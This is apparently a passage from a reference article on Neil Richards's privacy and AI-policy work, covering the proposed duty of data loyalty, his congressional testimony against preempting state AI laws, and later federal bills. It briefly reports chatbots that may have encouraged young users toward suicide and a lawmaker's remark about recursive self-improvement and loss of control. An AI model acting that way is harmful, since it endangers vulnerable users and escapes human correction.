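American law already requires loyalty from lawyers, trustees, guardians and company directors, but the word covers two duties. A lawyer must ultimately follow a client's instructions, even unwise ones, while a trustee managing a teenager's money can refuse to buy a sports car and pay for education instead. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog choose the trustee's version, the "best interests" rule, because ordinary users seldom understand a service well enough to give it useful instructions. If companies only had to follow instructions, they could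 also keep using "I agree" buttons to get the instructions they wanted.

The two versions usually give the same result. Neither would let a company secretly keep a deleted email for its own purposes. But a company acting in the user's best interests might hold the email briefly in case the user deleted it by mistake.

Richards and Hartzog accept that their rule is paternalistic, since some people may want advertising based on tracking. They answer that every duty of loyalty is somewhat paternalistic, and that people's informed wishes will rarely conflict with their best interests because people seldom form specific wishes about their data. This is plausible for obscure matters such as how long a company keeps its records, but less convincing for someone who knows that tracking funds a free service and prefers that to a subscription.

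They would impose the duty when four conditions hold:

- The company invites people's trust.
- People make themselves vulnerable by exposing their data or themselves to the company.
- The company controls their online experience and the processing of their data.
- People do in fact trust it, which they can show simply by using the service.

Richards and Hartzog think most websites and apps would meet the first condition and few would fail the others. The main limit on the duty is therefore its scope, which extends only as far as a person's exposure to the company. A dating app would have to consider its users' well-being in the choices and relationships it offers them, but would not have to make sure they brushed their teeth.

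The duty could also help people get into court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required claimants to show a harm closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognized. Richards and Hartzog expect a breach of data loyalty to qualify, because courts have for centuries treated betrayal by a fiduciary, such as a trustee, as a wrong. A skeptical judge could reject the comparison because a phone app is not much like a trustee.

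### The model statute

Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *Legislating Data Loyalty*, proposed a general duty of loyalty backed by stricter rules where companies have the most opportunity to exploit people. Richards, Hartzog and Francis (2023), in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, turned the idea into a statute that a state could pass. They built on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 federal bill, to show that their proposal was politically realistic.

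The statute imposes the duty on "covered entities", organizations that decide why and how to collect, process or transfer personal data. It exempts governments and small businesses. To count as small, a business must have average annual revenue of no more than $41 million, must not handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year for purposes other than payment, and must not be a data broker. Covered entities owe the duty to "trusting parties", the people who entrust them with their data and online experiences.

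A practice conflicts with those people's best interests if it gives the company a disproportionate share of the benefits relative to the risk it places on them, individually or collectively. A company may therefore still act in its own interest. In form, the duty is one not to betray people rather than one to help them. More specific rules apply in five contexts:

- Collection: a company may collect, process or transfer only the data strictly necessary for a service the person requested or for a "legitimate interest" of its own. This is a strict form of data minimization.
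- Personalization: targeted advertising must not conflict with people's best interests. The statute bans advertising based on tracking people across different companies' sites and apps.
- Gatekeeping: a company must secure the data it holds and guard against scraping, the automated copying of data by outsiders. Anyone who receives the data from it must accept the same duties by contract, and the people concerned can enforce that contract.
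- Influencing: a company may not use unfair, deceptive or abusive designs, including designs that exploit predictable biases.
- Mediation: a company that puts people in contact with each other must take reasonable precautions against the harm that may result, such as harassment.

Consent would not excuse a breach of the duty of loyalty. Richards and colleagues compare this to food safety law, under which a shopper cannot agree to buy unsafe food. People could sue, companies could not remove that right in their terms of service, and a court could order a company to give up what it gained from the breach. That remedy matters because an individual's loss from the misuse of data is often small or hard to prove.

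The exception for legitimate interests is surprising because it comes from European law, and in 2021 Richards and Hartzog had called the European version porous enough to admit many kinds of disloyal behavior. The model statute narrows it by defining a legitimate interest as a lawful aim that does not conflict with the best interests of reasonable trusting parties. This closes the gap, but only by requiring the court to apply the general test again.

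### Applying the duty to a flashlight app

The case of Brightest Flashlight Free shows what the duty would change. The Android app lit up a phone's screen and camera flash, and users downloaded it tens of millions of times. It also sent their location and device identifiers to third parties, according to Mondaq's *FTC Says App Developers Must Shine More Light on How They Use Data*. The FTC alleged that the privacy policy failed to disclose this and that an option to refuse sharing had no effect, as Grant (2013) reported in an app developers' magazine. The company, Goldenshores Technologies, settled in December 2013. It had to delete the data it had collected and notify users at the time of any future collection.

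The settlement dealt with the deception but left the company free to collect the same data again if it gave honest notice and the user agreed.

Under the model statute, an app with this many users would be too large for the small-business exemption, whatever its revenue. A flashlight app works without location data, so the company could collect it only by showing a legitimate interest. Selling the data to advertisers would be unlikely to qualify, because the company would take the money while users bore the risk of profiling or stalking and got no better service. Sending the data to advertising networks would also break the gatekeeping rule, and the useless opt-out would be deceptive design. The rules on mediation would not apply, since users don't interact with each other through the app.

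Goldenshores could still charge for the app or show every user the same advertisement for camping gear. If it added a feature that sent a lost hiker's position to rescuers, it could collect the location for that purpose but not for advertising.

The flashlight is an easy case because the data has nothing to do with the service. Social media is harder because recommending material is part of the service, and the company often takes people's time. In *Against Engagement*, which Hartzog (2023) cited in draft in written answers to a Senate committee, he and Richards criticize the business model in which more time on a service means more advertising and revenue. The model statute addresses part of this by counting captured attention as a loss. But people may spend an evening watching videos out of pleasure or compulsion, and the statute gives courts little help in telling which.

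### Objections and replies

The best-known criticism of this family of proposals targeted Jack Balkin's idea of treating data companies as "information fiduciaries". The law requires a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, to act in the interests of the person who trusts them. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubted that this could work for a company such as Facebook, because its directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who profit when it tracks users more closely. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose chief justice had written that directors must always pursue the stockholders' best interests.

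Richards and Hartzog reply in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* that the law often ranks competing loyalties. A law firm partner, for example, has duties to the other partners, but the client's interests sometimes come first. They add that many laws reduce profits without contradicting corporate law, and that a federal duty of loyalty would override state law just as the federal minimum wage does. In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020), corporate-law scholar Andrew Tuch also defended Balkin's model against the charge that it conflicts with Delaware law.

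This answers the legal objection, since directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. In practice, though, managers whose revenue depends on tracking will still decide, at least at first, what is good for users. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* reports that some critics also doubt that anyone would detect violations. Richards and Hartzog respond that the duty sets real limits on what companies may do, but this does not explain how an outsider would learn that a company had crossed them. The right to sue helps somewhat, because a lawsuit can force a company to produce its records.

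Khan and Pozen's other objection is political. They feared that the fiduciary model would encourage complacency about the platforms' power and lead reformers to give up on stronger regulation. A company could stop a few shabby practices, call itself trustworthy and carry on with the data trade. Richards and Hartzog deny that lawmakers must choose between loyalty and antitrust law: "Even loyal companies might need to be broken up." They also accept that the duty they propose might end some kinds of advertising.

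That is a good reply to the charge of timidity. Still, under the model statute, first-party advertising, which a company runs on its own site using data it collected itself, does not violate the duty. The largest platforms have the most data of this kind, so a ban on tracking across companies could hurt their smaller rivals more. Khan and Pozen's concern about entrenchment therefore applies to the details of the statute, even if they are wrong about the principle.

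Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argued in *Scaling Trust and Other Fictions* that both Balkin and his critics were responding to the difficulty of governing automated processes that run in real time on a vast scale. A trustee can get to know one beneficiary, while a platform makes decisions about millions of people whom nobody at the company has met. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2022), Hartzog and Richards answer critics of this kind by treating loyalty as a duty to groups as well as individuals. Under the model statute, the test is accordingly what would serve a reasonable trusting party. When the interests of different groups conflict, the statute's proposed legislative findings would have companies put the most vulnerable group first.

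This makes the duty workable, but also less like the loyalty of a lawyer or trustee and more like a safety standard for a mass-produced product. The difference matters little for limits on collecting data. The duty is harder to apply to a recommendation system, where a change that protects some users may deprive others of something they value.

Critics most often complain that the duty is vague. Richards and Hartzog compare it to negligence, another broad standard that courts have refined case by case. They also say some uncertainty is useful, because a company that does not know exactly where the line is will stay further from it. The five sets of specific rules largely answer the complaint, but the general test is still loose. Richards and colleagues quote it once with the word "disproportionate" and once with "significantly disproportionate", and a company's lawyers would argue at length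 over the difference. The statute also defines a reasonable trusting party partly as someone whose choices involve a reasonable allocation of risks and benefits, which is close to what the court must decide.

### The duty that directors already owe

Richards later returned to corporate law with Hartzog, Ryan Durrie and Andrew Serwin, the lawyer who had given evidence alongside him in the Schrems litigation. Their essay, *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, argues that Delaware law already imposes a kind of data loyalty. Delaware directors and officers owe their company duties of care and loyalty, and under the *Caremark* line of cases they must also oversee its main legal risks. Because companies themselves describe personal data as indispensable to their business, the essay argues, directors and officers must pay attention to where the data comes from, whether its use is lawful and whether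 that use can continue. Complying with current rules is not enough if a change in the law is foreseeable.

Directors owe this duty to the company because they manage its affairs, not its customers'. If they ignore the risk that its use of data is unlawful, the injury under corporate law is the fine, the lawsuit or the lost business. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company. In the flashlight case, a director who never asked whether Goldenshores could lawfully sell users' locations might have to compensate the company, while the people it had tracked would get nothing.

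Serwin and colleagues acknowledge that this duty differs from the one Richards and Hartzog proposed. This duty requires no new legislation, but it is difficult to enforce because *Caremark* claims generally require proof that directors acted in bad faith. A practice that harms customers may also satisfy this duty if it is lawful, profitable and likely to remain so.

### Bills and laws

No American legislature had enacted a general duty of data loyalty by mid-2025, although several had considered one. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got out of committee in the House of Representatives in 2022, but Congress did not pass it. Its first title was headed "Duty of Loyalty" and included data minimization, but it did not generally ban acting against users' interests. Serwin and colleagues thought national legislation unlikely in the near term. The European Union enacted a much narrower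 duty in its Data Governance Act of 2022, which required certain intermediaries to act in people's best interests when helping them exercise their data rights.

American bills have used the term "loyalty" loosely. The Data Care Act of 2019 would have prohibited a provider from benefiting at a user's expense only if the use of data caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or was unexpected and highly offensive. Another 2019 bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, defined loyalty mainly as avoiding deceptive or harmful data practices. The 2022 version of the Kids Online Safety Act required platforms to act in the best interests of minors, which is a rule of loyalty, but called this a duty of care, as Hartzog and Richards pointed out in IAPP's *We're So Close to Getting Data Loyalty Right*. The first two bills lend some support to critics who expect legislators to weaken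 the duty while keeping its name.

The idea has since reached chatbots in a North Carolina bill, SB 624, which would give chatbot platforms a duty of loyalty to their users. In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), the technology-policy think tank ITIF criticized the wording as vague and undefined by existing case law. It warned that companies trying to avoid liability might make chatbots harder for everyone to use. Utah's law on mental-health chatbots, signed in March 2025, is more specific and requires regular testing and the involvement of licensed professionals. Such rules are easier to follow than a general duty, but they cover only the dangers that legislators have already thought of.

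## Views on regulating artificial intelligence

On September 18, 2025, Richards testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee on whether Congress should preempt (override) state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but several Republicans on the subcommittee still wanted to stop states from writing their own rules. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), contains opening remarks by Richards and three other witnesses, and the questions that followed.

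### The argument against preemption

*Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (Richards, 2025) draws on his research with Hartzog and Ryan Durrie, a colleague at the Cordell Institute. It begins with the difficulty of defining AI, a cluster of changing technologies that companies are building into almost all software. Richards argues that a federal ban on state AI rules could therefore stop states from regulating nearly anything people do with a computer or a phone.

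Richards listed harms that had already appeared: "AI psychosis", chatbots that may have encouraged young people to kill themselves, invented cases in court filings and the theft of intellectual property. He also warned that AI could lead to new hacking methods and biological weapons, and he expected further harms that nobody can yet foresee, as happened with industrialization and the internet. At the hearing, he argued that lawmakers can be sure that AI will do harm, but not how. Taking away the states' power to respond would therefore be reckless in the legal sense, he said, because it would disregard an obvious risk.

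He then noted that while Congress passed no general privacy law, states required websites to post privacy policies, made companies disclose data breaches, stopped employers from demanding workers' social media passwords and restricted facial recognition without consent. Richards quoted Justice Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), which describes a state as a laboratory that can try out a policy "without risk to the rest of the country". Uncertainty about AI is also a reason not to regulate early, but on Brandeis's model, a state that makes a mistake can repeal its law, and the others can learn from it.

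Richards answered the complaint that regulation "stifles innovation" by arguing that people adopt technology when they trust it, and that law creates much of that trust. He said that without state privacy and security laws, Americans would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers. This is a weak example, because Amazon had been selling online for years before California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and federal law already limited what cardholders could lose to fraud. His broader point is easier to support: defense contracts, intellectual property law and consumer protection shaped Silicon Valley from the start.

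He asked Congress to reject broad preemption for now, and said it could still pass a general AI law after seeing how the states' different approaches worked.

### The case for preemption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, argued that small companies would struggle most with the cost of complying, and that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". He thought a patchwork of state rules would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot" while China was competing for the lead. He wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models (the most advanced AI systems) or requiring bias audits, but to let them keep their general laws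 on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection.

The number of pending bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. Thierer also attributed America's lead in digital technology to Congress's light regulation in the 1990s, while Richards attributed much the same success to state law. The country had both at once, so its success is not evidence of which of them mattered.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, made the stronger argument in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). He pointed out that a developer cannot feasibly train a separate model for every state, since each training run may take months. If California regulates how companies train a model, the whole country gets the model produced under California's rules. He contrasted this with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban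 the sale of pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. A farmer can build new pens for the Californian market without changing the product, since "a pig is a pig", but a model trained to meet one state's rules is a different product.

At the hearing, Frazier said that people forget Brandeis's condition that state experiments not put the rest of the country at risk. Richards had quoted the condition but did not explain how a state rule on training could meet it. Frazier's objection has less force against disclosure rules, because a company can publish its safety procedures without changing its model. Frazier called SB 53, a California bill requiring disclosures from AI developers and protecting whistleblowers, the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen. He would have let states regulate how people use AI within their borders.

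### Questions from the subcommittee

Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether a moratorium would also block lawsuits under the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. Megan Garcia, who was in the room, had brought such a lawsuit after her 14-year-old son killed himself after using a chatbot made by Character Technologies. Richards answered that a broad moratorium could impede such cases. He argued that negligence law had helped cars and railways succeed because people knew they could sue if a company behaved unreasonably.

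Johnson also asked where states should take the lead. Richards said particularly in the "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI", and his examples included employment discrimination and consumer protection. Frazier made a similar distinction between using AI and developing it, so the two disagreed less than their opening statements suggested.

Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether Congress had ever overridden state laws without replacing them. "I can't think of one," Richards said. In his written statement, Thierer gave two near-precedents. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating fares and routes as the federal government was giving up its own control over them, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 suspended certain state taxes on the internet. Both were far narrower than a general ban on state AI laws.

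Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, asked how a company with a single model could comply if one state required no testing, another required tests in 27 areas and a third in 35. Richards conceded that this would be "very challenging". He added that "it is not my position that there should be no preemption", and that he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute, which would naturally displace some state law. When Lieu asked about SB 53, Richards said he had not studied it closely enough to answer under oath.

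Richards later told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that members of both parties had received his testimony well. The transcript supports this only in part. Five Democrats questioned him, most of them sympathetically, but the chairman, Darrell Issa, was the only Republican who did. Issa praised his knowledge, said he "fully" agreed that states should be able to keep experimenting, and closed by acknowledging his warnings. Yet Issa had opened the hearing by attacking a "patchwork of conflicting State laws", and he sent written follow-up questions only to the other three witnesses. Another Republican, Kevin Kiley, called the idea that California's legislature was the right body to regulate AI "a fairly fantastical notion". No Republican on the subcommittee came out against preemption. Evidence of bipartisan support was stronger outside the hearing, as 17 Republican governors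 had signed a letter opposing the moratorium.

### Why half-measures fail

The testimony defended the states' freedom to legislate but said little about which laws they should pass. Richards addressed that in an essay of the same year with Hartzog, Durrie and Jordan Francis. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, criticize four popular approaches to regulating AI:

- **Transparency.** Seeing how a system works does not give anyone the power to change it. Someone who learns why an algorithm rejected their loan application still needs a legal right to challenge the decision.
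- **Technical improvement.** Engineers can reduce a system's bias without making its purpose any better. A facial recognition system that works equally well on every face is also a more effective tool for surveillance.
- **Ethics codes.** Companies readily promise to avoid practices that were never part of their business, and nobody can hold them to vague commitments.
- **Individual control.** This has the same weaknesses as notice and choice, and millions of separate decisions to click "I agree" do not add up to a good policy for society.

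The essay recommends transparency and work on bias as part of a larger scheme, but treats voluntary ethics codes as ineffective. Its main concern is that half-measures let lawmakers believe they have done enough. Hartzog (2023) had earlier given senators the same warning about audits and similar procedures: "A checklist is no match for the staggering fortune" that companies can make from people's data. The essay's preferred remedies include duties of loyalty and care, rules on design, a right for individuals to sue, and bans on the most dangerous systems.

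Hartzog and colleagues also reject two ideas that they think lead lawmakers to settle for too little. The first is that technology is neutral, so the law should regulate only its uses. They reply that design makes some actions easier than others, and that facial recognition gives power to whoever is watching. The second is that AI is inevitable. They reply that people build these systems and can decide not to, so lawmakers should ask whether a system ought to exist before writing safeguards for it. In their view, Maryland's law on police use of facial recognition helped legitimize the technology, whatever limits it imposed.

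This is in tension with Richards's answer to Johnson. If states regulate design as well as use, some of their laws will affect development, and Frazier's objection will apply. The essay also treats many state bills as half-measures, including dozens in 2024 that would have set up commissions or task forces. The states' early record on AI therefore looks weaker than the privacy record Richards praised to Congress. He could fairly answer that a moratorium would block stronger laws as well as weak ones.

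### Scraping, data minimization and Europe

In a Council on Foreign Relations webinar on February 11, 2026, Richards objected to the way AI companies scrape personal data from the web to train their models, as if "all of human experience is there to be scraped". He said the companies were asking for forgiveness instead of permission because they calculated that paying out a few million dollars would be worth it to make billions. He also criticized Zoom for introducing automatic transcripts and AI summaries of people's conversations without any public debate.

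Richards considers data minimization the missing limit. He argued that a reasonable privacy law confining companies to the data their services need would have prevented this kind of scraping and kept Clearview AI from building a facial recognition database out of photographs on the web.

Some wordings would let an AI company argue that its service is a chatbot and that the chatbot needs as much text as possible. The model statute Richards wrote with Hartzog and Francis is harder to evade, because someone whose old blog post ends up in a training set requested no service. The company would have to rely on the statute's narrow exception for legitimate interests.

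Enforcement is another difficulty. European and British law already required data minimization when Clearview was collecting faces, and a British regulator fined the company $9.4 million in 2022. The rule gave the regulator grounds to act but did not prevent the scraping. A limit on training data would also affect how companies develop models, so it is the kind of state law that Frazier thinks would have effects beyond the state's borders.

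Richards liked the impulse behind the EU AI Act but called it a "big, sprawling, messy thing" that leaves private actors to handle matters the law should settle. He still thought Europe was regulating technology more seriously than Congress or the American states, because "at least they're trying".

Richards dismissed the claim that law cannot keep up with technology as "nonsense". In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to cellphone location records, so police generally need a warrant to get them from a phone company. He blamed lobbying for the shortage of newer laws. Vermont's legislature passed a data minimization bill that would have let consumers sue, but the governor vetoed it, and lobbyists helped defeat an attempt to override the veto.

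His other example fits the explanation less well. He says a federal bill that included data minimization failed because California's Democrats feared it would interfere with their state's privacy law. That was a dispute over preemption, and it shows that protecting state laws can prevent the national protections Richards wants.

He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which brought great benefits but also dangerous workplaces, pollution and unsafe products. Societies eventually dealt with those problems through ordinary legislation, and he wanted lawmakers to approach AI the same way. The comparison supports his view that regulation and technical progress are compatible. It gives less support to waiting for the results of experiments, since many workers were hurt before laws were passed to protect them.

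### The executive order and the later bills

At the webinar, Richards counted three attempts to stop state AI regulation: the moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, a second effort during that fall's appropriations process, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025. He said the president had no power to declare state laws invalid. But the order also created a unit in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, which Richards said was within the president's authority. He expected it to be very significant, with the outcome depending on the courts.

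Colorado became "the test case", according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The state had passed a broad AI law in 2024, though its governor, Jared Polis, later supported a federal moratorium. According to *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026), Elon Musk's company xAI told a federal court in Colorado in spring 2026 that every choice in building its chatbot, Grok, was an expressive act and that Grok's outputs were protected speech. If courts accept that argument, federal legislation will matter less, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states.

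Richards had already rejected a similar argument about social media. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the First Amendment rights at stake belong to people, not corporations, and that Facebook is not like the *New York Times* because its business is selling data. That distinction is weaker against xAI, whose product generates text. However, courts have not simply accepted the AI companies' position. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to dismiss it despite the argument that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

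In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

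The draft addresses part of Richards's argument, because it would replace some state rules with federal ones and would last three years rather than ten. It also distinguishes between development and use, a distinction he came close to accepting at the hearing. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft.

In February 2026, Richards predicted no federal action for two to three years. Congress had still not passed a moratorium by early December. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the Democrats won the midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard had become possible.

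### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Richards's work on AI concerns personal data, manipulation and the power of the companies that build and use AI. His most recent public comments, in October 2026, were about video privacy and advertising. His warnings about the Android Fallacy concern who should be responsible for a robot's actions, not whether people could lose control of robots.

Richards has mentioned catastrophic risk at least twice. His testimony lists biological weapons, in a single clause, among the dangers that states should be free to address. Frazier, by contrast, argued that the federal government should address them because they threaten the whole nation. Kiley raised loss of control more directly at the hearing. He said that AI might pass a threshold such as recursive self-improvement, in which it builds better versions of itself, and that "we only get one shot" at getting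 this right. State experiments would then be a poor guide, because nobody could learn from a failure. Kiley asked no questions, and Richards did not respond.

*Against AI Half Measures* briefly discusses superintelligence. It calls the claim that such a system threatens humanity's existence a branch of the "Inevitability Narrative", and reports that prominent AI ethicists consider the subject a distraction from more immediate harms. It then quotes Hartzog's view that if AI causes existential harm, industry will be the engine and governments will be "contributing or asleep at the wheel". The passage gives no separate view from Richards, and no work of his own on loss of control has been found.
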